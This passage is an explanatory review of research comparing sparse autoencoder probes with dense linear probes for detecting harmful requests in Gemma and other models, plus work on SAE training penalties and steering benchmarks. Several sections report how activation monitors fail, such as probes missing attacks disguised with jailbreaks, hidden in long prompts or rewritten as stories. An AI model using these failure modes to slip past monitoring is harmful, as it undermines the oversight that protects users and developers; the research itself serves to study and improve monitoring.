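Max-pooling generally worked best, but the fixed token was about as good. The team suspected that the model already collects information about a request at the end of the user's turn, so pooling would add little. Anthropic researchers had found a larger benefit from pooling on a biology task.

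Tillman and Mossing (2025), two researchers at OpenAI, reported results that fit this explanation in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They trained probes on activations from GPT-4o. Max-pooling greatly helped their SAE probes detect harassment and violence, but hurt them on the sentiment of film reviews, where the last token seemed to carry most of the signal. Max-pooling also made probes on raw activations worse. A maximum is meaningful for a latent that stands for a concept, but usually not for a single raw activation value.

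Smith and colleagues chose the latents for *k*-sparse probes in two ways, which gave similar results. In the first, they ranked latents by how much their average values differed between harmful and harmless training prompts, and kept the top *k*. In the second, they trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes most weights to zero. They adjusted the penalty until about *k* latents remained, then retrained the probe on those latents without the penalty.

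The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This isn't useful in practice, since the raw activations are available, but it tests whether the SAE keeps the information a probe needs. To make the test fairer, the team finetuned the SAEs on chat data, because it suspected that the original Gemma Scope SAEs had missed concepts specific to conversations.

### Dense probes beat sparse ones

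The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set, so it scored a randomly chosen harmful OOD prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. The team was surprised that a linear probe could do so well on a task that seemed so complex, and expected that companies could already use probes to monitor their models cheaply.

Single latents did much worse and failed to fit even the training set. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data significantly improved the best single latent, which in some cases came close to the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set but never matched it.

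The probes improved with more latents, but Smith and colleagues described the improvement in two ways. In the introduction, they wrote that probes needed about 20 latents to fit the training set and that these probes were distinctly worse than dense ones on OOD data. In the results section, they wrote that five or more latents largely closed the gap to the dense probe, though a small gap generally remained. Both can be true if five latents close most of the gap and about 20 are enough for a full fit. The *k*-sparse probes were nearly perfect on new prompts from the training sources but did worse than dense probes on OOD data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

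The reconstruction probes showed where some of the performance went. The figures below are how much worse a probe did on the reconstructions than on the raw activations:

| SAE | Training | Validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the original SAE lowered the out-of-distribution score from about 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe then ranked about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless requests wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for a probe on the raw activations. The drop on the validation set was tiny. The SAE had preserved the information needed to separate HarmBench from Alpaca, but had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in other datasets.

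The toy SAE from the first section, which rebuilt (3, 0.2) as (2.75, 0), shows how this can happen. A linear probe on the raw activation can detect the slight sign of a question by giving the second number a large weight, but no probe on the reconstruction can, because the second number is now zero. An SAE is trained to rebuild activations using few active latents, so it can drop a small part of an activation that matters a lot for a particular task.

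Finetuning recovered only about a fifth of the OOD loss in reconstruction, although the team estimated that it closed about half the gap between SAE probes and dense probes. These comparisons are probably noisy. The team couldn't distinguish the results of several versions of finetuning, and thought a larger dataset might have shown differences.

The dense probe's score of 0.999 also left almost no room for improvement, so the experiment could show that SAEs were worse but not that they were better. In an exchange that Marks copied into the comments, Nanda wrote that it would have been fine for SAEs to perform almost as well as the probe, but that a clear gap implied they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad.

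### The question-mark latent

The SAEs helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. When the researchers checked the data, they found that the harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful ones, from HarmBench, were all instructions. A probe could therefore do well by treating every question as harmless, without learning anything about harm.

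The validation set could not have exposed this flaw, because its prompts came from the same two sources. The dense probe's scores would not have exposed it either, since its weights are thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. The researchers found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and rewrote both datasets in a common format before the final experiment. They were not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data.

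Cleaning the data probably helped the dense probe at least as much as the SAE probes. A dense probe can use any direction in the activation, including one for questions, and nothing in the original training data would have penalized this. On OOD data, it might then have missed harmful questions and flagged harmless instructions. The SAEs may therefore have contributed to the near-perfect baseline that outperformed them. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this made their results understate the value of SAEs, though they only presumed that an uncleaned dataset would have hurt the dense probe.

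SAEs are less useful for finding flaws in a dataset if simpler tools can find the same ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found spurious correlations without SAEs by looking at the texts on which a linear probe scored highest. Smith and colleagues thought this would probably have worked for them too. They also pointed out that the SAE doesn't have to come from the model being monitored. Because the flaw is in the data, a researcher could check a dataset with an SAE for a small open model, then train a probe on a larger model that has no SAEs.

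### How far to trust the dense probe

Other researchers have since found that probes for harmful requests often learn this kind of shortcut. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used some of the same datasets. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on Gemma 3 4B to tell HarmBench from Alpaca was 98.6% accurate on unmodified prompts, but it correctly classified only 24.5% of the rewritten HarmBench prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to 90.5% when the researchers paraphrased the rewritten prompts, showing that the probe had relied heavily on how HarmBench prompts are worded.

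They also trained probes on a different set of harmful prompts, called ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on HarmBench. For Gemma 3 27B, accuracy fell from 99.4% to zero. Accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, so it can be low even when a probe ranks prompts well. If harmful prompts score −1 and harmless ones −5, a threshold of 0 misses every harmful prompt, although the AUROC is 1.0. But a shifted threshold can't fully explain this result. The same probe wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in another dataset. Those prompts scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC between the two sets could be at most about 0.90.

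Smith and colleagues had protected their probe against some of this by cleaning the formatting and by training on harmless tasks that contained harmful text. But their OOD test may also have been easier than it looked, because they trained on HarmBench and included AdvBench in the OOD set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with 17 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench averaged 71.1% when each was left out alone, but fell to 44.6% when both were left out, because the two are close to each other in the model's activations and training on one helps a probe classify the other.

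Google DeepMind's later work shows the limits of simple probes more directly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), including Conmy, Nanda and Shah, who had worked on the March post, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks, 70.5% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

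Averaging is the main problem with long prompts. If one token scores 4 and the other 999 score 0, the average is 0.004. A better design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short harmful passage still stands out. With a small neural network in front, this probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, but it missed 42.5% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories to disguise them. Google DeepMind has used what it learned to deploy probes for Gemini. Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt, so they can be valuable even if they are not close to perfect.

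The generalisation problem remained in October 2026, when David and Fomin (2026) tested a simple improvement in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message, and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. This raised AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about four points on average, on a 100-point scale. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, AUROC rose from 81 to 91. An instruction to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as one to choose between "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin did not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

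These results suggest that the score of 0.999 was specific to one carefully cleaned test, though the SAE probes still did worse on that test. Which kind of probe does better can change with the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin found that raw activations beat SAE latents on held-out datasets, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.838. On Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2% against 68.3%. Tillman and Mossing had mixed results. Their max-pooled SAE probes generally beat raw probes on the last token when the test data resembled the training data, but generalised worse in two of four tests on a different kind of data.

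### Noise, spurious correlation and true signal

To think about why the sparse probes had generalised badly, Smith and colleagues distinguished three things a probe can learn. Noise is a pattern that exists only in the training examples. A spurious correlation also holds for new examples from the same source, but not elsewhere. True signal predicts the concept everywhere.

Consider an exaggerated version of the question-mark problem, in which all the harmful training prompts are instructions and all the harmless ones are questions. Suppose that, by chance, every harmful prompt in a small training set also mentions a city and no harmless one does. In the OOD data, harmful and harmless prompts are equally likely to be questions and equally likely to mention a city. Three classifiers that each use a single clue would have these AUROC scores:

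| Clue | Kind of pattern | Training | New prompts, same sources | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a city | Noise | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is an instruction | Spurious correlation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Asks for help to cause harm | True signal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training can't distinguish the clues. New prompts from the same sources show that the city clue is unreliable, but only the OOD test shows this for the instruction clue. More data also removes noise, because a coincidence that holds for ten prompts is unlikely to hold for 4,000. In the real experiment, both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on the validation set, so noise was not the problem. The team concluded that SAE probes were more prone than dense probes to rely on spurious correlations.

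A dense probe can mix the clues and still rank prompts well, depending on the weights. Suppose it adds one point for harm and one for being an instruction. In the OOD data, harmful prompts then score 2 or 1 and harmless ones 1 or 0, equally often. A quarter of the pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt are ties, so the AUROC is 0.875. If being an instruction adds only 0.2, harmful prompts score 1.2 or 1 and harmless ones 0.2 or 0, so the ranking is perfect even though the probe still uses the spurious clue.

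Limiting a probe to a few latents helps only if the latents that best predict the training labels are also the ones that track harm. Suppose the SAE has a clean latent for questions, and a latent for harm that fires on only three-quarters of harmful prompts and on no harmless ones. On the training data, the question latent separates the classes perfectly (with a negative weight), while the harm latent has an AUROC of 0.875. A probe limited to one latent would therefore use the question latent. On OOD data its AUROC would fall to 0.5, while the harm latent would still have an AUROC of 0.875.

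### Why the sparse probes may have failed

Smith and colleagues listed four possible explanations and guessed that the cause was a mixture of them. Better SAEs could solve some of these problems but not others, so it matters which contributed most.

**Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.** If so, a sparse probe could not reproduce the labels even with a perfect SAE that had one latent for each concept the model uses. This could be a fundamental problem with SAEs, since people want to monitor concepts like harmful intent. The problem could instead be the concept, which is vague and depends on the labellers' values. But a dense probe generalised almost perfectly, which would be surprising if the labels were so arbitrary. Finetuning the SAE on real conversations also brought a single latent much closer to the concept, which is some evidence against this explanation.

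The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly. For example, the harm latent fires on only three-quarters of harmful prompts. Feature absorption would cause this if, say, a latent for weapons fired in its place on some prompts. A sparse probe would then need several latents to cover what one should have covered. If so, the method needs more work, and finetuning shows that training details matter.

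**Some of the right concepts may be missing from the dictionary.** The probe would then have to approximate them with the latents it has, which might work on the training sources and fail elsewhere. Better SAEs could fix this too. The reconstruction probes are the most direct evidence for this explanation. They were not limited to a few latents, so they could still have used a concept that the SAE had merely split across several latents. They still lost 0.048 on OOD data, which means that the SAE had discarded or distorted something useful. That loss can't fully explain the sparse probes' problems, because a probe limited to a few latents also has to choose the right ones.

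The SAE may represent spurious correlations just as well as true signal. SAE training doesn't favour concepts related to harm over others, such as question marks, that happen to distinguish two datasets, so a sparse probe won't favour the harm-related ones either. If this is the problem, a person could read the latents and remove the irrelevant ones before training the probe. But the team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, and the sparse probes still did worse than dense probes.

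Fomin tested removing spurious latents on a larger scale. For each of the 50 latents with the largest weights in an SAE probe, Fomin measured how much of the weight remained when the probe was trained without one of the datasets. A latent counted as a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset removed more than half its weight. Fourteen of the 50 counted as shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 22 on Gemma 3 27B. Six of the 14 fired much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a researcher who checked only how often they fired would have thought them useful.

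Removing the 14 latents changed the AUROC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and removing the 22 latents on Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin concluded that other latents had made up for the missing ones, and did not claim that the shortcuts caused the poor generalisation. Removing a bad latent could matter more in a probe with only 20 latents, because fewer others could replace it.

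## What did the March 2025 post find about training and scoring sparse autoencoders?

When the SAE probes performed worse than dense probes, the team first suspected that its SAEs were poorly suited to the task. Gemma Scope included SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but the team had trained them on pretraining text formatted as user messages, with none of the model's own replies (rollouts).

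### Training SAEs on conversations

Smith and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data alone, and they finetuned the Gemma Scope SAEs on chat data. Both improved the probes, with no significant difference between them, so the team used finetuning, the quicker method, for the rest of the work.

The researchers also varied the finetuning. They started from SAEs for the base model (before chat training) and for the chat model. In some runs they began with a partly trained SAE, so that the total number of training steps matched an ordinary SAE's. In others they first re-initialised some of the latents, because latents that already represented other concepts might not adapt to new ones. They also mixed the prompts used to train the probes into the finetuning data. None of these changes made a systematic difference to the probes.

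The auto-interpretability scores differed a little more. Starting from the base model's SAEs gave slightly better scores than starting from the chat model's, as long as the team did not re-initialise any latents. With re-initialisation, finetuning could leave an SAE less interpretable than the original chat SAE, even though its probes were better. The team suggested this might be because finetuning is short, so the new latents had much less training than the ones they replaced. The old latents had also counted towards the score whether or not they helped detect harm.

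The team's default advice was to take an SAE trained on pretraining data and finetune it on a small amount of chat data. The case for this is mainly convenience, since one noisy task could not show which method gives the best SAEs. The team later used this approach for Google's Gemma 3 chat models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) finetuned the base models' SAEs on user prompts from two public datasets and replies written by the chat models. Training settled faster this way, and researchers could compare each chat SAE directly with the base SAE it came from.

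Other work suggests that the choice of data can matter a lot. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models only on 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance in the activations than SAEs trained on broad data. The researchers attributed this to the fixed number of latents in an SAE, which broad training data uses up on common, generic patterns.

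### Weighting scores by how often latents fire

Comparisons like these depend on how researchers average the auto-interpretability scores, and Callum McDougall argued in the March post that the usual average can mislead. For each description, the team prompted the language model with texts from across the latent's range, including some on which the latent did not fire. The score was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true strengths of firing on new texts, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

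Researchers had usually given every latent the same weight in the average. The team had done so in its own earlier work, leaving out latents that fired too rarely to judge. But a person who reads a text with an SAE sees only the latents that fire on it, and a latent that fires on half of all tokens will turn up constantly. In this invented SAE with 10,000 latents, nearly all are easy to interpret:

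| Latents | Share of tokens on which each fires | Score | Average number active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,990 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The plain average is (9,990 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 10,000, or about 0.90. To weight by frequency, multiply each latent's score *s* by its firing frequency *p* and divide by the total frequency:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}=\frac{0.999\times 0.9+5\times 0.1}{0.999+5}\approx 0.23$$

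On an average token, about six latents are active, and five of them have descriptions that predict almost nothing. The weighted score reflects this, unlike the plain average.

McDougall's own example was more extreme. Suppose an SAE has *M* latents and each activation has *N* numbers. *M* − *N* of the latents each respond to one specific pair of neighbouring tokens, which makes them trivial to describe. The other *N* copy the rest of the activation and explain nothing. For Gemma 2 9B, with 3,584 numbers per activation and an SAE of 131,072 latents, the copying latents would be under 3% of the dictionary. The SAE would score very well on the plain average even though those latents did most of the reconstruction.

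Weighting has the opposite weakness. A latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour might fire once in a million tokens, so the quality of its description would make no visible difference to the weighted score. The weights also depend on the text, so the same SAE can get different scores on different data. For example, a latent that is common in conversations may be rare on web pages. The team recommended plotting both averages, though it relied more on the weighted one.

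### Why the L0 penalty allows very frequent latents

The weighted scores mattered because JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have a few latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these often look uninterpretable. In one of the team's 2024 SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of the 131,072 latents, or about 80, fired very frequently.

Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith traced the problem to the sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE's penalty is proportional to L0. Take a batch of *B* tokens, and let $\hat p_i$ be the fraction of them on which latent *i* fires. The average number of active latents per token is then

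$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[f_i(\mathbf{x}_b)>0]=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}[f_i(\mathbf{x}_b)>0]\right)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat p_i=M\bar p$$

where the symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it does not, and $\bar p$ is the average firing frequency. The only step is to swap the order of the two sums, counting by latent instead of by token. Since *M* is fixed, the penalty depends on the average frequency and on nothing else about how firing is spread across latents.

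One latent that fires on 50% of tokens adds as much to L0 (0.5) as fifty latents that each fire on 1%. If the single latent lowers the reconstruction error even slightly more than the fifty do, training will favour it. Much the same is true of TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents on each token but don't limit how often any one latent can be active.

### A penalty on high frequencies

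The researchers' fix was to add a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. The new penalty, which they called the quadratic-frequency penalty, can be written as

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat p_i\left(1+\frac{\hat p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

The first part is the old L0 penalty. The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second part becomes as large as the first. For latents that fire much less often than $p_0$, the penalty is roughly proportional to frequency, as before. For latents that fire much more often, it grows roughly with the square. The team chose $p_0$ to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. With $p_0$ = 0.1 and λ = 1, three ways of spreading the same amount of firing compare as follows:

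| Firing pattern | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent on 50% of tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3.0 |
| Five latents on 10% each | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.0 |
| Fifty latents on 1% each | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55 |

The frequent latent's penalty is now more than five times the combined penalty of the fifty rare ones, which has barely changed. The researchers considered penalising only the square of the frequency, which would have removed the need to choose $p_0$. But for a given average frequency, the sum of squares is smallest when all latents fire equally often, so this penalty would have discouraged not only very frequent latents but also very rare ones, which an SAE needs for rare concepts.

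To test the new penalty, the team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, using instruction-tuning data. The penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution much the same. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty at the same L0, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

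The effect on interpretability was less clear. The plain averages showed no clear pattern, with Gated and TopK SAEs slightly ahead at some levels of sparsity. On the frequency-weighted scores, the new SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs, but Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. Most SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, which researchers would expect if sparsity helps to separate concepts, but the new ones became more interpretable beyond a certain L0. The team had no good explanation for this and did not look into it further.

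The team was also unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement. It had not tested the SAEs on steering or probing, or combined the penalty with other recent changes to SAE training. Training might also lower the penalty by splitting one unreadable latent into several less frequent ones that are just as unreadable. Going by the table, replacing one latent that fires on 50% of tokens with five that each fire on a fifth of those tokens cuts the penalty from 3.0 to 1.0, without making the model any easier to understand. The researchers thought the same thing might be happening in Gated SAEs.

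### Are frequent latents real?

The most serious doubt was whether to remove these latents at all. In the comments on the three researchers' snippet, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader asked how they knew that the latents weren't parts of something the model represents all the time. Such latents would fire often and might look uninterpretable at a glance. A penalty that broke them up could then raise the interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse description of the model. The reader also found the penalty ad hoc, asking why the spread of frequencies should matter when the standard sparsity loss has a rationale in describing activations as briefly as possible.

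The reader then noticed that the snippet's conclusions raised the same concern. One of the researchers replied that something like this was plausibly happening, and that they would probably have checked further if the team had continued with SAEs. Another defended ad hoc training methods, which have often worked surprisingly well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader agreed with the principle but did not think auto-interpretability scores reliably measured that.

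*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a later 2025 workshop paper, found that most high-frequency latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. Retraining an SAE from a different random start gave different high-frequency latents, but together they covered the same part of the activation space. The region therefore seems to be a property of the model, while the particular latents an SAE uses to cover it are partly arbitrary.

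The pairs make sense if the model represents some quantity on a scale. For example, one number in the activation might represent how far a token is through its sentence, from −1 at the start to 1 at the end. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it would need two with opposite directions to cover the scale, and each would fire on about half of all tokens. With the values used in the table, the new penalty for this pair would be 6.0, compared with 1.0 for the L0 penalty.

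Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are a by-product of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the part of the activation space that its dense latents covered, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the space covered by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE did learn dense ones. Training for longer also did not reduce the number of dense latents.

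Some of the dense latents had identifiable functions. Some tracked position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which the model needs at every token, for example to predict a full stop. Others, in the last layers, raised or lowered the probability of all words starting with a certain letter. Another pair affected the model's confidence in its next-word predictions, and removing the pair increased that confidence.

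Auto-interpretability scores can be unfair to frequent latents, as one group of them shows. Latents in this group seemed to follow whatever a text was about. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two topics the output was closer to. For the pairs that worked best, the verdict was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the example topics came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A single description for all texts would fit such a latent badly, even though it has a consistent effect within each one.

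Sun and colleagues wrote that their results challenge attempts to remove dense latents with ad hoc penalties, and cited the March snippet, which their co-author Rajamanoharan had also co-written. But they had explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and did most of their analysis on a single small model. They suspected that some of the unexplained latents were noisy mixtures of sparse features. If so, a penalty might be right for some frequent latents and wrong for others, a possibility the March post had also raised.

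The team kept using a frequency penalty. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that all the Gemma Scope 2 models had such a penalty. The main penalty now grows with the square of the gap between the number of active latents and a target number, and a smaller second term penalizes high-frequency latents. With an aggressive setting, McDougall and colleagues could eliminate all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. On Gemma 3 1B, they again found that frequent latents were slightly less interpretable. They measured this with automated scoring, which still relies on one description per latent.

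## What did other studies find when they compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines?

Google DeepMind's March post tested SAEs on only one task, which may have suited them badly. Other researchers compared SAEs with simple methods on more than a hundred classification datasets and on steering a model towards 500 concepts. The simple methods usually did better. The gap in steering has narrowed since researchers learned to choose latents better, but instructing the model in the prompt still works best.

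### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they ranked Gemma Scope latents by how much their average values differed between the two classes and used the top 16 or 128. They repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

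The baseline was a set of five standard classifiers that use the raw activations: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers asked whether someone who already had these five would gain anything from SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

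Adding an SAE probe to the candidates can lower the test score. Suppose the linear probe scores 0.90 on both the validation and the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.87 on test. The researchers would pick the SAE probe for its higher validation score, and the test score would fall from 0.90 to 0.87. If they had instead tried many SAEs and reported whichever did best on the test data, SAE probes would have won some comparisons by luck alone.

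With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers were not surprised, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. They expected SAEs to help when the training data was poor, for much the same reason as the Google DeepMind team. They tried four kinds of difficulty:

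| Difficulty | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Five baselines, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Five baselines, with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | Linear probe against a 128-latent SAE probe | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
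| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | Linear probe against one SAE probe | SAE probes often generalised worse |

In some of these settings, an SAE probe had the best validation score on as many as 40 datasets, so a researcher would often have chosen one, but that choice didn't improve results on the test data.

The study used the same layer for every task, although a model may represent some concepts more cleanly at another layer. Kantamneni and colleagues also conceded that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might have only a mild advantage over a linear probe. Underperformance at probing is therefore weaker evidence against using SAEs to discover unknown concepts than against using them as classifiers. Later probing results, such as Fomin's tests on two models, were also less one-sided.

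### How early gains disappeared

The main positive result for SAE probes came from Anthropic. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed the baselines at detecting misuse of biology. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

They used max-pooling both for the SAE latents and for the raw activations in the baseline, which probably weakened the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that this kind of pooling works poorly on raw activations, and built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to use:

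$$s=\sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u\cdot\mathbf{q}}}$$

Training finds a direction **q** that sets how much weight each token gets and a direction **v** that sets the token's score. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with scores of 0, 4 and 0, and their products with **q** are 0, 3 and 0. The middle token gets a weight of about 0.91, so the prompt scores about 3.6. A plain average of the scores would give about 1.3.

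The researchers compared the methods on 60 of their datasets, chosen at random. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. With max-pooling, they beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added the new baseline and allowed both methods to use either pooling or the last token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Anthropic's result could still be correct for its own biology misuse dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain. SAE probes do beat simple baselines on a few datasets, but a win on one is weak evidence that they will win on another.

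The most favourable result in the study came from a flawed dataset, CoLA, which is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often fired on sentences that CoLA labelled grammatical, and many of these did look ungrammatical. A linear probe also revealed the problem. Three language models then labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them.

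The single latent and the linear probe were about equally accurate overall when scored against the corrected labels. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the latent did better than a 128-latent probe, which did considerably better than the linear probe. This is probably because a single latent has almost no capacity to learn the labelling mistakes. The latent must have done worse than the linear probe on the correctly labelled sentences, since their overall accuracy was about equal.

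### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept already had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

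A language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for each concept. The test examples included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, another model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

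The simplest competitor was the difference in means, the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. The researchers also tested LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning that adjusts a model through a small set of added weights, and their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to do both jobs. These are the average scores over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
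|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Bad latent descriptions seem to explain most of the SAEs' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues chose the best latent using the training examples instead of the descriptions, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But this method needs the same labels as a linear probe, so it loses the SAE's advantage of not needing labels. It also did only about as well as counting words.

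Better detection did not improve steering. The latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than the others, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, was among the worst at steering. A direction that can be used to detect a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. The April 2024 success with the anger latent was therefore not typical, at least when researchers picked latents by their descriptions.

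### Choosing latents by what they do

A few months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the benchmark had used the wrong latents. Some latents mostly detect patterns in the input, and others mostly affect the output. A latent's description is usually based on the texts on which it fires, so it is a poor guide to the latent's effect on the output.

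For example, one latent at an early layer fired strongly on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly did nothing useful, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent, at a later layer, promoted the word "hair". At a suitable strength, it made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

Their test for useful latents needs no examples of the concept. They compare the latent's direction with the model's vocabulary to find which words it should promote. Then they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the latent and check whether those words become much more likely to come next. The size of the change is the latent's output score. Few latents both detect a pattern well and affect the output strongly.

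Steering with only the SAE latents that had an output score of at least 0.1 gave a steering score of 0.546 on the AxBench concepts for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 for SAEs, 0.602 for LoRA and 1.075 for prompting at that layer. At layer 31, the filtered latents scored 0.470, compared with 0.140 for SAEs in the original benchmark.

These figures make the filter look better than it is. When Arad and colleagues repeated the benchmark, they got 0.293 and 0.387 without a filter, so filtering alone multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also removes concepts from the average if their latents fail the test, and it doesn't help anyone steer towards those concepts, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts.

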